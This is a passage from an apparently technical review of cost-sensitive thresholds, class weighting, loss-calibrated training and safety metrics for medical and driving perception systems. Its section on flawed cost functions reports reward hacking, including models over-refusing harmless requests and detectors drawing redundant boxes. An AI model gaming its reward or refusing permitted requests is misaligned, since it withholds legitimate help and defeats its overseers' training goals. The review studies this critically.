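| 0.05 to 0.10 | 22,800 | 74 | 308 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 21,293 | 100 | 213 |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | 6,099 | 54 | 113 |

If these were the only settings available, choosing 0.05 would imply that the cost of a missed cancer is between 308 and 649 readings, and choosing 0.20 would imply that it is between 113 and 213.

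The scores can't be read as probabilities, because only 0.39% of the women with scores between 0.05 and 0.20 had cancer. The implied cost ratio therefore has to be calculated from counted errors. The usual formula would give a very different answer, a ratio of 4, because it would treat a score of 0.20 as a 20% chance of cancer.

The rate also depends on which errors count. Radiologists missed some of the same cancers when they originally read these mammograms. If those cancers are excluded, the higher threshold misses 111 more cancers, and the rate is 397 readings for each. Bernstein and colleagues also suppose that, with fewer mammograms to read, radiologists might find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in the remaining ones, although nobody yet knows the real figure. They report that the lower threshold would then cause no additional missed cancers, but their table implies about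 nine fewer missed cancers than without AI, which makes the rate about 340.

With fewer readings, the higher threshold would also avoid another 3,359 false alarms, in which healthy women are called back for tests. The US health professionals in Hendrix's survey weighed a missed cancer about as heavily as 230 false alarms, so they would consider 111 more missed cancers as bad as about 25,500 false alarms. The avoided callbacks offset only a small part of that. To prefer the higher threshold, the professionals would have to consider each reading saved worth about half a false alarm.

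Bernstein and colleagues do not recommend a threshold. They say the relative values of the outcomes are hard to define and, once defined, hard to justify. That is true, but any threshold a clinic picks will still imply such values.

Bernstein and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.20 with Youden's J, a standard statistic equal to sensitivity (another name for recall) plus specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared) minus one. They call the result "mathematically optimal", but Youden's J gives missing 1% of the women with cancer the same weight as sending 1% of the women without it for a needless reading. With 864 women in the first group and 113,365 in the second, a missed cancer counts as about 131 times as bad as a needless reading. The maximum-likelihood rule has the same hidden assumption, that harm rises in proportion to rarity.

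### Different thresholds for different patients

In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) adjusted thresholds separately for hospital inpatients and outpatients in Munich. They lowered each threshold until another percentage point of sensitivity would raise the alert rate (the share of all X-rays that the AI flags) by more than one percentage point. The results for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) are below.

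| Patients and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients, manufacturer's 0.145 | 46.8% | 98.0% | 10.6% |
| Outpatients, adjusted 0.009 | 87.2% | 69.3% | 44.0% |
| Inpatients, manufacturer's 0.145 | 76.3% | 88.8% | 40.6% |
| Inpatients, adjusted 0.033 | 93.5% | 66.4% | 59.1% |

The manufacturer's setting missed more than half of the outpatients with fluid. At the rates of fluid seen in the study, the lower adjusted thresholds produced about 2.3 extra false alarms for each extra outpatient found and 1.5 for each extra inpatient. Anyone who thinks a miss is several times as bad as a false alarm would accept both changes. For lung nodules in inpatients, the adjustment raised the threshold, which cut the alert rate from 38.7% to 22.0%. The higher threshold still found 10 of the 11 patients with nodules, but that sample is too small to show that sensitivity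 was unaffected.

Within a single group of patients, the stopping rule that Rudolph and colleagues present as an alternative to Youden's J is equivalent to it. The overall alert rate is the average of the alert rate among the sick (the sensitivity) and the alert rate among the healthy, weighted by the size of each group. If the sensitivity and the overall alert rate both rise by a point, the rate among the healthy must also rise by a point, which is the condition for stopping under Youden's J. Their thresholds differ from the usual ones because they took sensitivity from 563 emergency X-rays and alert rates from 15,786 routine ones. The thresholds transferred imperfectly to the inpatients above, where sensitivity rose by 17.2 points and the alert rate by 18.5, so the change fails their own test.

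The rule also implies costs that few doctors would choose. It makes missing a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) in an inpatient only 1.15 times as bad as a false alarm, because almost half of inpatients have one. It makes missing a collapsed lung 39 times as bad as a false alarm in an outpatient but 7 times as bad in an inpatient, only because the condition is rarer among outpatients. Rudolph and colleagues describe their thresholds as the limit of what is justifiable, but someone with a cost ratio of 10 for pleural effusion would flag more patients. The main argument against flagging more is that doctors may start to ignore an AI that flags most of their patients, but this harm should be counted in the cost of a false alarm.

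A calibrated probability already accounts for a disease being more common in one patient group than another, so if the costs of errors are the same, the best threshold is too. Separate thresholds make sense when the same score corresponds to different probabilities of disease in the two groups, as often happens with uncalibrated scores, or when an error does more harm in one group. Recalibration corrects the first problem and a different cost ratio corrects the second, whereas adjusting a threshold directly mixes the two corrections.

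### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain, which adds a row to the cost matrix. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs r and abstaining costs a, whatever the truth. The system should then

- report nothing if the probability is below a/r;
- report a person if it is above 1 − a;
- abstain in between.

Abstaining might mean slowing gently until the next few images arrive. If the cost ratio is 10 and abstaining costs 0.3, the car abstains when the predicted probability is between 3% and 70%. If abstaining costs more than 0.91, the car never abstains, and the single threshold of 9.1% applies again. Someone must therefore decide how bad it is to abstain, just as they must for the other errors.

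The mammography system either clears a mammogram or passes the decision to a radiologist, and never diagnoses cancer itself. The cost of passing it on includes both the reading and any error the radiologist makes. Without AI, radiologists missed 148 of the 864 cancers in the study and called back 8% of the healthy women. A designer who assumes that the human always gives the right answer will make the system abstain too often.

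When a car's vision system abstains, the car has less time to act. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kamale and colleagues, 2023) simulates a car approaching a traffic sign that becomes clearer as the car gets closer. The system issues no label until the estimated risk of the best label falls below a limit, set at €10,000 in the main examples. A lower limit means fewer costly mistakes but later labels. One sign that was expensive to misread was not labelled until the last of six time intervals.

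### Choosing by the worst outcomes

Liu and colleagues also replaced the expected cost with conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes. They estimated the costs of confusing ten kinds of sign, in thousands of euros, from likely fines and damage. The system picks the label with the lowest CVaR. When the image was poor, it usually chose "construction", because the car responds to that sign by driving slowly and carefully.

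With noisy or blurred images, this rule led to the right driving action nearly 20% more often than the highest-probability rule. The comparison doesn't show that CVaR was responsible, because Liu and colleagues introduced the cost table and CVaR together. A rule that minimised the expected cost from the same table might have done as well.

The risk estimate can also miss consistent errors. The system processes several images in quick succession, estimates how often each label would rank first, and treats those frequencies as the probabilities that each label is true. If the network misreads a sign the same way every time, the estimated risk is zero. The method measures how much the network's output varies, which is useful against random noise but does not replace calibration.

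With only two classes, using CVaR has the same effect as raising the cost ratio. Suppose a miss costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and the rule averages the cost over the worst 10% of outcomes. If the probability of a person is 1%, staying silent has a CVaR of (1 × 10 + 9 × 0) / 10 = 1. Reporting a person also has a CVaR of 1, because false alarms fill the whole of the worst 10%. The threshold for reporting a person is therefore 1%, compared with 9.1% under a rule that minimises expected cost. That rule would need a cost ratio of 99 to give the same 1% threshold.

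Applying CVaR to each image also fails to account for the number of images. In the earlier example of a million unclear shapes, each with a 5% chance of being a person, the CVaR rule would report them all, at a total cost of about 950,000, and the expected-cost rule would report none, at a cost of about 500,000. If the errors are independent, the expected-cost rule's total hardly varies, and even its worst 10% averages about 504,000. The CVaR rule therefore nearly doubles the cost without protecting against a bad year. The case for CVaR is stronger when errors occur together, as when fog spoils the calibration of every car in a city on the same morning. But the worst outcomes to average are then bad days for the whole fleet, and a rule applied to one image at a time can't take those into account.

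## Training a model on the costs

A new decision rule can't separate things that the network has learned to treat alike. Suppose a small network gives a 10% probability of "person" to every thin upright shape beside the road, and one in ten of these shapes really is a person, so the probability is calibrated. With a cost ratio of 19, the threshold is 5%, so the car reports all the shapes and raises nine false alarms for each person it finds. With any threshold above 10%, it misses everyone. To do better, the network has to learn during training to tell people from the other shapes.

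Ordinary training doesn't account for how much harm each error would do. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the network gave to the true class. Like accuracy, it counts every pixel equally, so a small network may use its limited capacity on the edge between road and pavement, even when other errors would do more harm. *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cobb, Roberts and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a sensor that warns of engine failure. Its predictions matter most near the critical temperature, where a model that is accurate on average may be poor.

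### Class weights, and counting the costs twice

The simplest remedy multiplies each example's loss by a weight for its true class:

loss = −(1/n) Σ_i w(y_i) log p(y_i|x_i)

People then have to supply only 19 numbers for a street scene instead of 342. But a class weight can't reflect what the object was mistaken for, so a person reported as a vehicle counts the same as a person reported as road.

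The weights also change the network's probabilities. If "person" has weight w and everything else has weight 1, a flexible network with plenty of data no longer settles on the true probability p, but on

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With a weight of 10, a true probability of 9.1% becomes a predicted probability of 50%. The highest-probability rule therefore reports a person whenever the true probability is above 9.1%, the same threshold that the cost-based rule gives for a cost ratio of 10.

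A team that then applies the 9.1% threshold to q counts the costs twice. The network's output reaches 9.1% when the true probability is only 0.99%, so the system behaves as though the cost ratio were 100, the square of the ratio people gave. On 10,000 shapes with evenly spread probabilities, this adds about 770 false alarms and avoids about 41 misses, or about 19 extra false alarms for each miss avoided. People had judged a miss to be only 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

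For a cost ratio r and a training weight w, the correct threshold on the network's output is

threshold = 1 / (1 + r/w)

This gives 50% if the weight equals the cost ratio, and the usual threshold if the weight is 1.

Cobb and colleagues may have counted the costs twice in a simulated diabetes test. They trained one network with class weights and then chose its diagnoses by expected utility, which is higher when costs are lower. The network cleared patients only when their results were extremely clear, and it achieved lower utility than an unweighted network with the same decision rule. Cobb and colleagues attributed this to excessive caution and to overfitting on mislabelled patients. Counting the costs twice would produce the same caution, and the test doesn't separate the explanations.

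### Large networks can ignore the weights

The formula for q assumes that the network can't fit every training example, but large networks often can. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images classified as dogs no longer depended on the class weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, while models that differed only in their random starting point did so 78% of the time.

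Weighting training examples affects which ones a network gets wrong, so it has no such effect on a network that can get them all right. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this formally. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it by treating a weight of 10 as ten copies of an example. On separable data, training tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and extra copies of a point don't move that boundary.

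Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. Once an example is on the correct side of the boundary by a margin z, cross-entropy falls roughly as e^(−z), so widening the margin by 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) cancels a weight of 10. Margins keep growing throughout training, so the extra 2.3 matters less and less. They used a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/z, for which an example with a weight of 10 needs a margin about 3.2 times as wide before its influence on training matches an ordinary example's, however long training lasts. Their loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

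Weighting the loss does help a network learn rare classes early in training, though. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it was learning all four at a similar rate by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights.

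Many vision teams stop training early anyway, because they fine-tune an existing network for a few passes over the data. Byrd and Lipton also found that batch normalisation and L2 regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) restored some of the example weights' effect. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting when engineers retrain only the last layer, which has too few parameters to fit every example.

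So weighting can work, but its strength depends on settings that have nothing to do with harm. A weight of 10 may act like any number from 1 to 10, depending on when training stops. If a team then applies the 9.1% threshold, the true threshold could be anywhere from 9.1% down to 1%. The team has to measure the weights' effect on labelled images that it kept out of training and did not reweight. Temperature scaling can't remove the effect, because it divides the network's raw scores. A weight adds a constant to those scores, so the correction has to add a constant too.

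### Resampling and very large cost ratios

A team can also show the network more examples of the class whose errors do more harm, or fewer of the others. Repeating examples has the same long-run effect as weighting them, so it carries the same risks of fading and double counting. Discarding examples is different because it removes information. In Byrd and Lipton's tests, discarding examples still changed the networks' answers at the end of training, when weighting did not. In segmentation, a team can repeat only whole photographs or crops, so repeating pedestrians also repeats the road around them. For their aircraft detector, Corso and colleagues chose training images by the risk of the situation instead of by class.

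Very large weights make training unstable. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples show a person, and those have a weight of 1,000 while the rest have a weight of 1. The effective number of examples, by the standard formula (Σw)²/Σw², is then only about 121. With batches of 16, the size of the training updates would vary sharply, because about 85% of batches contain no person, and in the others each example of a person has 1,000 times the weight of an example without one. A lamp post mislabelled as a person would also count as much as 1,000 correctly labelled examples of other objects.

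Byrd and Lipton found that models with more extreme weights took longer to settle. A language model that engineers normally fine-tune for three or four passes through the data needed more than 100. To test the effect of wrong labels, Cobb and colleagues randomly reassigned half of the training labels in a set of handwritten digits. The network with class weights ended up with lower utility than the one without.

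A team can use the threshold formula to get round this. For a cost ratio of 1,000, it could train with a weight of 10 and apply the remaining factor of 100 through the decision threshold, which would be 1 / (1 + 100), or about 1%. This works only if the weight really has the effect of a cost ratio of 10, which the team would need to check.

### Weighting by danger

Like a fixed cost matrix, a class weight ignores how far away a pedestrian is. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, trace attempts to do better to a conceptual proposal by Chih-Hong Cheng in 2020. They credit the first working version to Liao, Cheng, Esen and Knoll in 2023, who added a penalty for misplacing the corner of an object nearest to the car. Lyssenko and colleagues wanted to reduce outright misses instead. Their loss for a pedestrian is

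loss = −α(1 − p)^(γ − κ) log p

where p is the probability the detector gives the pedestrian, α and γ are constants (γ is 2), and κ is a danger score from 0 to 1. Two-thirds of the score depends on how soon a collision could happen if the pedestrian moved in the worst possible way, and one-third on distance. When κ is zero, this is the focal loss, a common loss that reduces the influence of objects the detector already recognises.

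A maximum danger score multiplies the focal loss by 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability the detector assigns to the pedestrian. This makes the loss 10 times as large for a pedestrian the detector gives 90%, but only 1.1 times as large for one it gives 10%. The formula therefore mostly restores weight to dangerous pedestrians who are easy to detect, and adds little for those the detector is overlooking.

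Lyssenko and colleagues fine-tuned two detectors on recorded drives. Among pedestrians within 20 metres who could be hit within 1.7 seconds, recall rose from 88.1% to 90.6% for one detector and from 91.8% to 95.0% for the other. Overall precision hardly changed. But the test data contained only 159 such pedestrians, so the first detector found about four more people and the second about five, and chance could explain gains that small. Using distance alone as the danger score gave the same recall for these pedestrians, but lower precision. The method doesn't score the danger of false alarms, which Lyssenko and colleagues leave to future work. Kaul and colleagues add that such loss functions target particular classes and don't measure how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each error.

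### Covering the near side of an object

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) deals with objects that the detector finds but puts in the wrong place. A 3D detector draws a box around each object, and standard scores count an error of a metre the same whether the box is too far away or too close. If the box for a truck is a metre too far away, the car has a metre less room than its planner calculates, whereas a box that is a metre too close only makes the car brake early.

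Their requirement, called Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC), has two parts. Seen from the car, the predicted box must cover the whole of the true one. Seen from above, its nearest point and visible corners must be no farther away than the true ones. The score is

USC = share of the true box covered × average distance ratio

where the distance ratio is the true distance divided by the predicted distance, capped at 1. A truck 20 metres away that the detector covers fully but places at 22 metres scores about 0.91. (The paper's formula takes the larger of the ratio and 1, but its description requires the smaller.)

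A box that is too big or too close still gets full marks, so a detector trained on USC alone could satisfy it with enormous boxes. For training, Liao and colleagues use a graded version of intersection over union called EC-IoU. Each point of the true box gets a weight of

(distance to the box's centre / distance to the point)^α

so the near side counts for more, and a larger α strengthens the effect. The score is then

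EC-IoU = weighted overlap / (weighted true area + excess predicted area)

Suppose a narrow object straight ahead extends from 8 to 12 metres away. Predictions of 7 to 11 metres and 9 to 13 metres both score 0.60 on ordinary overlap. With α set to 2, the closer prediction scores 0.66 and the farther one 0.54. Excess area lowers the score, so predicting enormous boxes no longer helps.

In one experiment, the researchers trained two camera-based detectors for six more passes with this loss. Averaged over three runs, both the safety scores and ordinary accuracy were slightly better than with the detectors' usual loss. In another experiment, they added the loss to SparseDrive, a model that learns detection and planning together, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

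| Training | Collision rate | Standard detection score | EC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.111% | 52.43% | 42.46% |
| With EC-IoU, α = 2 | 0.086% | 51.68% | 43.15% |
| With EC-IoU, α = 4 | 0.078% | 51.46% | 43.25% |

With the stronger setting, the collision rate fell by 30% and the standard detection score fell by about one point. The model with the highest standard score had the highest collision rate.

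The test identified these collisions by comparing the car's planned path with recorded traffic, so other road users couldn't react and the car's own mistakes couldn't build up. Interactive simulation supports the method only indirectly. In the researchers' earlier work, a score combining USC with the standard detection score had a correlation of 0.925 with the simulated collision rate, compared with 0.806 for the standard score alone. That study compared detectors and didn't test whether training on EC-IoU prevents crashes.

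Liao and colleagues also tested detectors that combine a car's sensors with roadside ones. The combined systems found more of what mattered to the car but tended to place objects slightly too far away, which is the error that EC-IoU penalises. Liao and colleagues estimate that roadside sensors could cut collisions at an intersection with automated cars from 5.48 a year to 2.67. This estimate deserves little weight because they assume a straight-line relationship between detection scores and collisions, and treat chance variation in yearly crash counts as though differences between detectors had caused it. The same formula predicts a negative number of collisions for an intersection with fewer than 1.44 a year.

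Engineers choose α here and the danger formula in the pedestrian loss, and a survey's cost ratio has no place in either.

### Loss-calibrated inference

Cobb and colleagues' own method puts the whole cost matrix into training. A Bayesian neural network keeps a range of plausible parameter settings instead of one. Calculating that range exactly is impossible, so every approximation is wrong somewhere, and loss calibration tries to put the errors where they cost least. The loss is

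loss = ordinary loss − Σ_i log Σ_c u(h_i,c) p(c|x_i)

where u(h,c) is the utility of reporting h when the truth is c, and h_i is the report that currently has the highest expected utility for image i. Training alternates between updating the network and updating these reports.

Engineers have to convert the costs into utilities that are not negative. In the diabetes example, a cost of £0 became a utility of 2 and a cost of £100 became 0. How strongly people's costs affect the network depends partly on where engineers set zero. Adding 10 to every utility would leave all the decisions unchanged, but the extra term would then have almost no influence on training, because the logarithm changes little between 10 and 12.

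The extra term also makes the network more confident in the report it already favours, so its outputs are no longer plain probabilities. For patients with a 40% chance of severe diabetes and a 60% chance of being healthy, a flexible network trained with the same diabetes costs would output about 54% for severe diabetes instead of 40%.

Cobb and colleagues tested the method on a small collection of street scenes, with higher utilities for recognising pedestrians, cyclists and cars.

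| Network | Utility, highest-probability rule | Utility, cost-based rule | Accuracy, cost-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.619 | 0.676 | 78.1% |
| Class weights | 0.633 | 0.682 | 79.6% |
| Loss-calibrated | 0.652 | 0.685 | 81.8% |

Changing only the ordinary network's decision rule raised utility by 0.057. Loss-calibrated training added 0.009, so the rule change accounted for about 86% of the total gain. But the training preserved more accuracy and raised the overlap score for pedestrians from 6% to 13%, which is still very poor.

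The handwritten-digit test was meant to show that loss-calibrated training helps networks with limited capacity. With clean labels, the three kinds of training gave similar utility at every network size. The loss-calibrated network gave higher utility only when half of the labels were random. The experiment therefore doesn't support limited capacity as a reason to train on costs, although it is a good reason in theory.

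### Training on expected cost or a reward

A more direct approach is to make the loss equal to the expected cost:

loss = Σ_i Σ_k c(k,y_i) p(k|x_i)

Using expected cost as the loss takes every entry in the cost matrix into account. With a cost ratio of 10, the loss is lowest when the network outputs a 100% probability of a person if the true probability is above 9.1%, and 0% if it is below. The network therefore learns which decision to make, but its output no longer shows the true probability. It also learns slowly from its worst mistakes. If it gives a real person a probability of 0.1%, the gradient towards the correct answer is about a hundredth of the gradient from cross-entropy, despite the tenfold cost. Starting with a network that has already had ordinary training avoids most of this problem.

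For a detector that outputs a list of boxes, nobody can add up the costs of all possible lists. Reinforcement learning samples a few instead. Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, begin with a normally trained model, draw two outputs for each image and score both. They then change the parameters in the direction

(R(y) − R(y′)) ∇ log P(y|x)

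where R is the reward, y and y′ are the two outputs, and ∇ log P(y|x) is the direction that makes y more likely. If y scored higher than y′, the model becomes more likely to produce it. With a reward for finding objects and a small penalty for duplicate boxes, average recall rose from 54.4% to 68.4%.

The reward can be any number, including a person's rating. But one of their experiments ran for 30,000 steps, each with 128 images and two outputs per image, so it needed about 7.7 million scores. People couldn't supply that many, so human judgements would have to be built into a formula or a model that imitates people's ratings. Such formulas already include error costs. In that experiment, which labelled every region of an image, a correct region added its overlap score to the reward and a spurious one subtracted 0.3. If correct regions overlap by 80%, the model raises its expected reward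 by reporting any region with more than a 27% chance of being correct. The engineers chose the 0.3, and a cost ratio from a survey could replace it.

### Models that exploit a flawed cost function

A model trained on a reward learns whatever raises the reward, including things nobody wanted. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-R1*, rewarded a model for its average precision, a standard detection score, and found that it produced redundant boxes. They fixed this by multiplying the reward by

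min(1, number of true objects / number of predicted boxes)

so that a model that draws 12 boxes around three objects keeps only a quarter of its reward.

Designers can easily leave out the penalty for false alarms by accident. *MedMO* (2026) describes a reward for finding abnormalities in medical images that penalises both missed and spurious boxes. When an image has no true boxes, however, the reward is fixed at 0.5, so this part of the reward does not penalise false alarms on a healthy patient's scan.

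Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately trained models with a reward that strongly favoured refusal. The models answer questions about images and should refuse only risky requests. A larger AI model judged the results. The smallest model exploited the reward in 42.6% of its responses, often by refusing harmless requests. The largest did so in 18.3%, but 54.9% of its responses were worse than before this training. A reward that also compared answers with a reference reduced the largest model's figures to 11.9% and 26.4%. A detector penalised heavily for misses and barely for false alarms could fail in the same way, reporting people everywhere while its training score improved.

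### Changing the rule or retraining

The methods differ in what people must supply and in how much work a change of mind causes.

| Method | What people supply | If the costs change |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-based rule | Cost matrix | Replace the matrix |
| Class weights or resampling | One number per class | Move the threshold if the weights' real effect is known; otherwise retrain |
| Danger-weighted loss | Nothing; engineers choose a danger formula | Retrain if the formula changes |
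| Loss-calibrated inference | Cost matrix, plus a zero point for utility | Retrain |
| Expected-cost loss | Cost matrix | Retrain |
| Task reward | A score for any output, usually as a formula | Retrain |

A team should normally change the rule first, which brought most of the benefit in Cobb and colleagues' street scenes. To decide whether to retrain the network as well, the team can look at the images it is uncertain about. If people can easily tell the pedestrians from the posts, the network hasn't learned to use information that is in the image, and retraining could help. If people can't tell them apart either, retraining won't help, and the system needs a better camera or a closer view.

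Retraining can be quick. Liao and colleagues' runs took 4 to 18 hours on four processors. The larger burden is repeating the safety tests, which the team has to do because a retrained network makes new errors. *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (2021) explores adjusting a Bayesian network to the costs after training instead.

Costs are likely to change, because surveys improve and regulators revise their limits. A team that retrains a network on costs should therefore also keep one trained without them. Suppose the cost ratio rises from 10 to 50, which lowers the threshold from 9.1% to 2%. The system should now report shapes with a 5% chance of being a person, but not those with a 0.1% chance. If the network is calibrated and was trained without costs, the team only needs to change the threshold. A network trained on the old expected costs may give both kinds of shape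 a probability close to zero, and then no threshold can separate them.

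## Testing whether the errors now match the harm

After changing a system's decision rule or retraining it, a team has to test whether its errors now do less harm by people's own ratings. The simplest test applies the cost matrix to labelled images that the team has not used for training or for setting thresholds:

average cost = (1/n) Σ_i c(k_i,y_i)

where k_i is what the system reported for image i and y_i is the truth. Suppose two detectors examine 10,000 images, 100 of which show a person, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

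| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 40 | 60 | 99.0% | 0.086 |
| Detector B | 15 | 235 | 97.5% | 0.054 |

Detector A is right more often, but its errors do 60% more harm. A would still be the better choice for anyone who uses a harm ratio below 7.

The ranking of the detectors also depends on how common people are in the test images. Suppose the team adds photographs of pedestrians until 1,000 of the 10,000 images show a person, and each detector keeps the same error rates. B now does less harm on average at any ratio above 0.64. A team with a ratio of 5 would choose B, although A would do less harm on roads where only one image in 100 shows a person. To avoid this, the team can weight each test image by how often scenes like it occur in use.

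### Net benefit

Medical researchers often use a closely related score called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP is the number of sick people the system finds, FP is the number of false alarms and t is the threshold. If t comes from a cost ratio, t/(1 − t) is 1 divided by that ratio. With a ratio of 20, each false alarm cancels one-twentieth of a correct detection, so detector A has a net benefit of 0.0057 and detector B 0.0073. At a given ratio, net benefit ranks systems in the same order as average cost. Its advantage is that a system that never reports anything scores 0, so a negative score means that people would be better off without the system.

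Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, trace the formula to an 1884 paper by Peirce. They tested seven versions of three AI systems on 663,606 mammograms from Moscow. They counted a mammogram as positive if the radiologist reported it as suspicious, and 2.9% of the mammograms were positive by this definition.

The study prints the standard formula but sets its thresholds with two altered ones, the first of which subtracts healthy women whom the AI correctly cleared. The new threshold is the point where the two curves cross, which does not maximise net benefit. Compared with thresholds from Youden's J, average sensitivity rose from 64% to 87% and specificity fell from 80% to 49%. Specificity ended up between 48% and 51% for all seven versions, so the method seems to send about half of healthy women for a further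 reading whatever the system. (The abstract reports a threefold reduction in false positives, but the results show a threefold increase. One system's new threshold is also printed as 0.6, up from 0.20, although raising a threshold can't increase sensitivity.)

The published figures are still enough to apply the standard formula. The table gives the resulting net benefit per 10,000 women for the latest version of the first system, assuming that 2.9% of its mammograms were suspicious.

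| Cost ratio | Youden threshold | New threshold | Flag every woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | −241 | −681 |
| 50 | 178 | 163 | 96 |
| 100 | 193 | 213 | 193 |
| 200 | 201 | 239 | 241 |

The Youden threshold is best up to a ratio of about 63, and the new threshold from there to about 179. Above that, the clinic would do better to ignore the AI and have a radiologist read every mammogram.

Pamova and colleagues defend the new threshold by comparing costs in the Russian health system. A false alarm costs up to 4,886 roubles, and treating breast cancer costs about 305,000 roubles at stage 1 and 553,000 at stage 3. If a miss delays treatment from stage 1 to stage 3, it costs as much as 51 false alarms, which is too few to justify the new threshold. But the 4,886 roubles include the screening itself, which every woman receives anyway. Without the screening, a miss costs as much as 129 false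 alarms, which is enough to justify the new threshold. Both figures hold only if every suspicious mammogram shows cancer. If only one in four did, they would fall to about 13 and 32, and the Youden threshold would be the better choice on money alone. None of these figures includes the harm of dying from a cancer found too late.

### Testing over a range of costs

A table like this also helps when people disagree, because the team can compare systems without first agreeing on a ratio. If everyone's ratio for the mammograms lay between 70 and 170, they would all choose the new threshold, even if some thought a miss was more than twice as bad as others did. In the earlier example, where 90 people had a ratio of 10 and 10 people had a ratio of 1,000, everyone would prefer detector B to detector A because both ratios are above 7.

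The team should plot net benefit or average cost for every ratio that people gave, and include the options of reporting nothing and reporting everything. If the threshold can still be changed, the team should score each system at its best threshold for each ratio, because a good network may fail the test if its threshold is badly chosen. The team needs the rules for combining people's answers only if the curves cross within the range of ratios they gave.

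### Scoring a detector by the car's plan

In driving, the harm from a missed detection depends on distance, speed and the car's path, so researchers have designed scores that use the scene to estimate how important each error is.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed judging a detector by how much its errors change where the car plans to go. They trained a neural network to predict a car's position over the next four seconds or so from a map and the objects detected in the previous two seconds. Its training data came from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, and included 1.2 million recorded paths. To score a detector, they run this planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the two predictions:

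PKL = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(position at t+Δ | true objects) ‖ p(position at t+Δ | detected objects) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A perfect detector scores 0. The worst error by a leading detector of the time was a phantom vehicle directly in front of the car, which made the planner predict that the car would stop.

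To test whether people agreed with PKL, the researchers chose 75 scenes in which PKL and the usual nuScenes score ranked two sets of errors in opposite orders of danger. Online workers gave 730 answers, 79% of which matched PKL's ranking. But some workers' comments showed that they thought the car had actually hit something, so not all of them had understood the task.

PKL measures a change of plan, which isn't the same as harm. The planner's input has eight layers, three for the map and five for object positions at different times, and none shows an object's type. A missed pedestrian and a missed barrier of the same size in the same place therefore get the same score. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) adds that the planner isn't given the car's route, so it may lack the information to predict which way the car will turn at an intersection. The score can also miss sudden braking.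 *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives an example in which perception errors made a car brake far more abruptly while PKL hardly changed, and proposes a score based on the planner's own costs instead.

### Scoring by collision zones and injuries

A score by Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, includes an estimate of injuries. They first presented it at a conference in 2020. Its inputs are the detections and the true positions, speeds and types of all road users. It begins with ordinary measures of detection and tracking quality, then predicts everyone's movements for slightly longer than the car needs to brake to a stop. A missed object is critical if it would come closer than the safe distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of driving rules. The method estimates the speed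 of the resulting collision and multiplies the score by a factor for the worst one in the image:

| Likely result of the collision | Factor |
|---|---|
| Little or no effect | 0.9 |
| Minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Serious injuries | 0.5 |
| Death | 0 |

In one street scene, a detector found five of nine objects with no false alarms, but one of the four it missed was a cyclist on a collision course, so the scene scored 0. On KITTI, a set of drives recorded in Germany, the detector Faster R-CNN had a higher average precision than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). A gap of 0.02, reported without a margin of error, is weak evidence that YOLOv3 was safer.

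Volk and colleagues chose the factors mainly by dividing the scale from 0 to 1 into levels. A probable death therefore lowers the score only twice as much as a serious injury and ten times as much as a harmless bump. Because only the worst collision counts, missing five pedestrians lowers the score as much as missing one. False alarms affect the score only through the ordinary quality measures, which count them all equally.

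Two of the same researchers later worked with others on a successor that also covers lane detection. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give each object a weight equal to its criticality multiplied by the severity of a collision with it. For vehicles, criticality depends mainly on the time to collision (TTC) in seconds:

criticality = 1 / (1 + e^(3(TTC − 2.5)))

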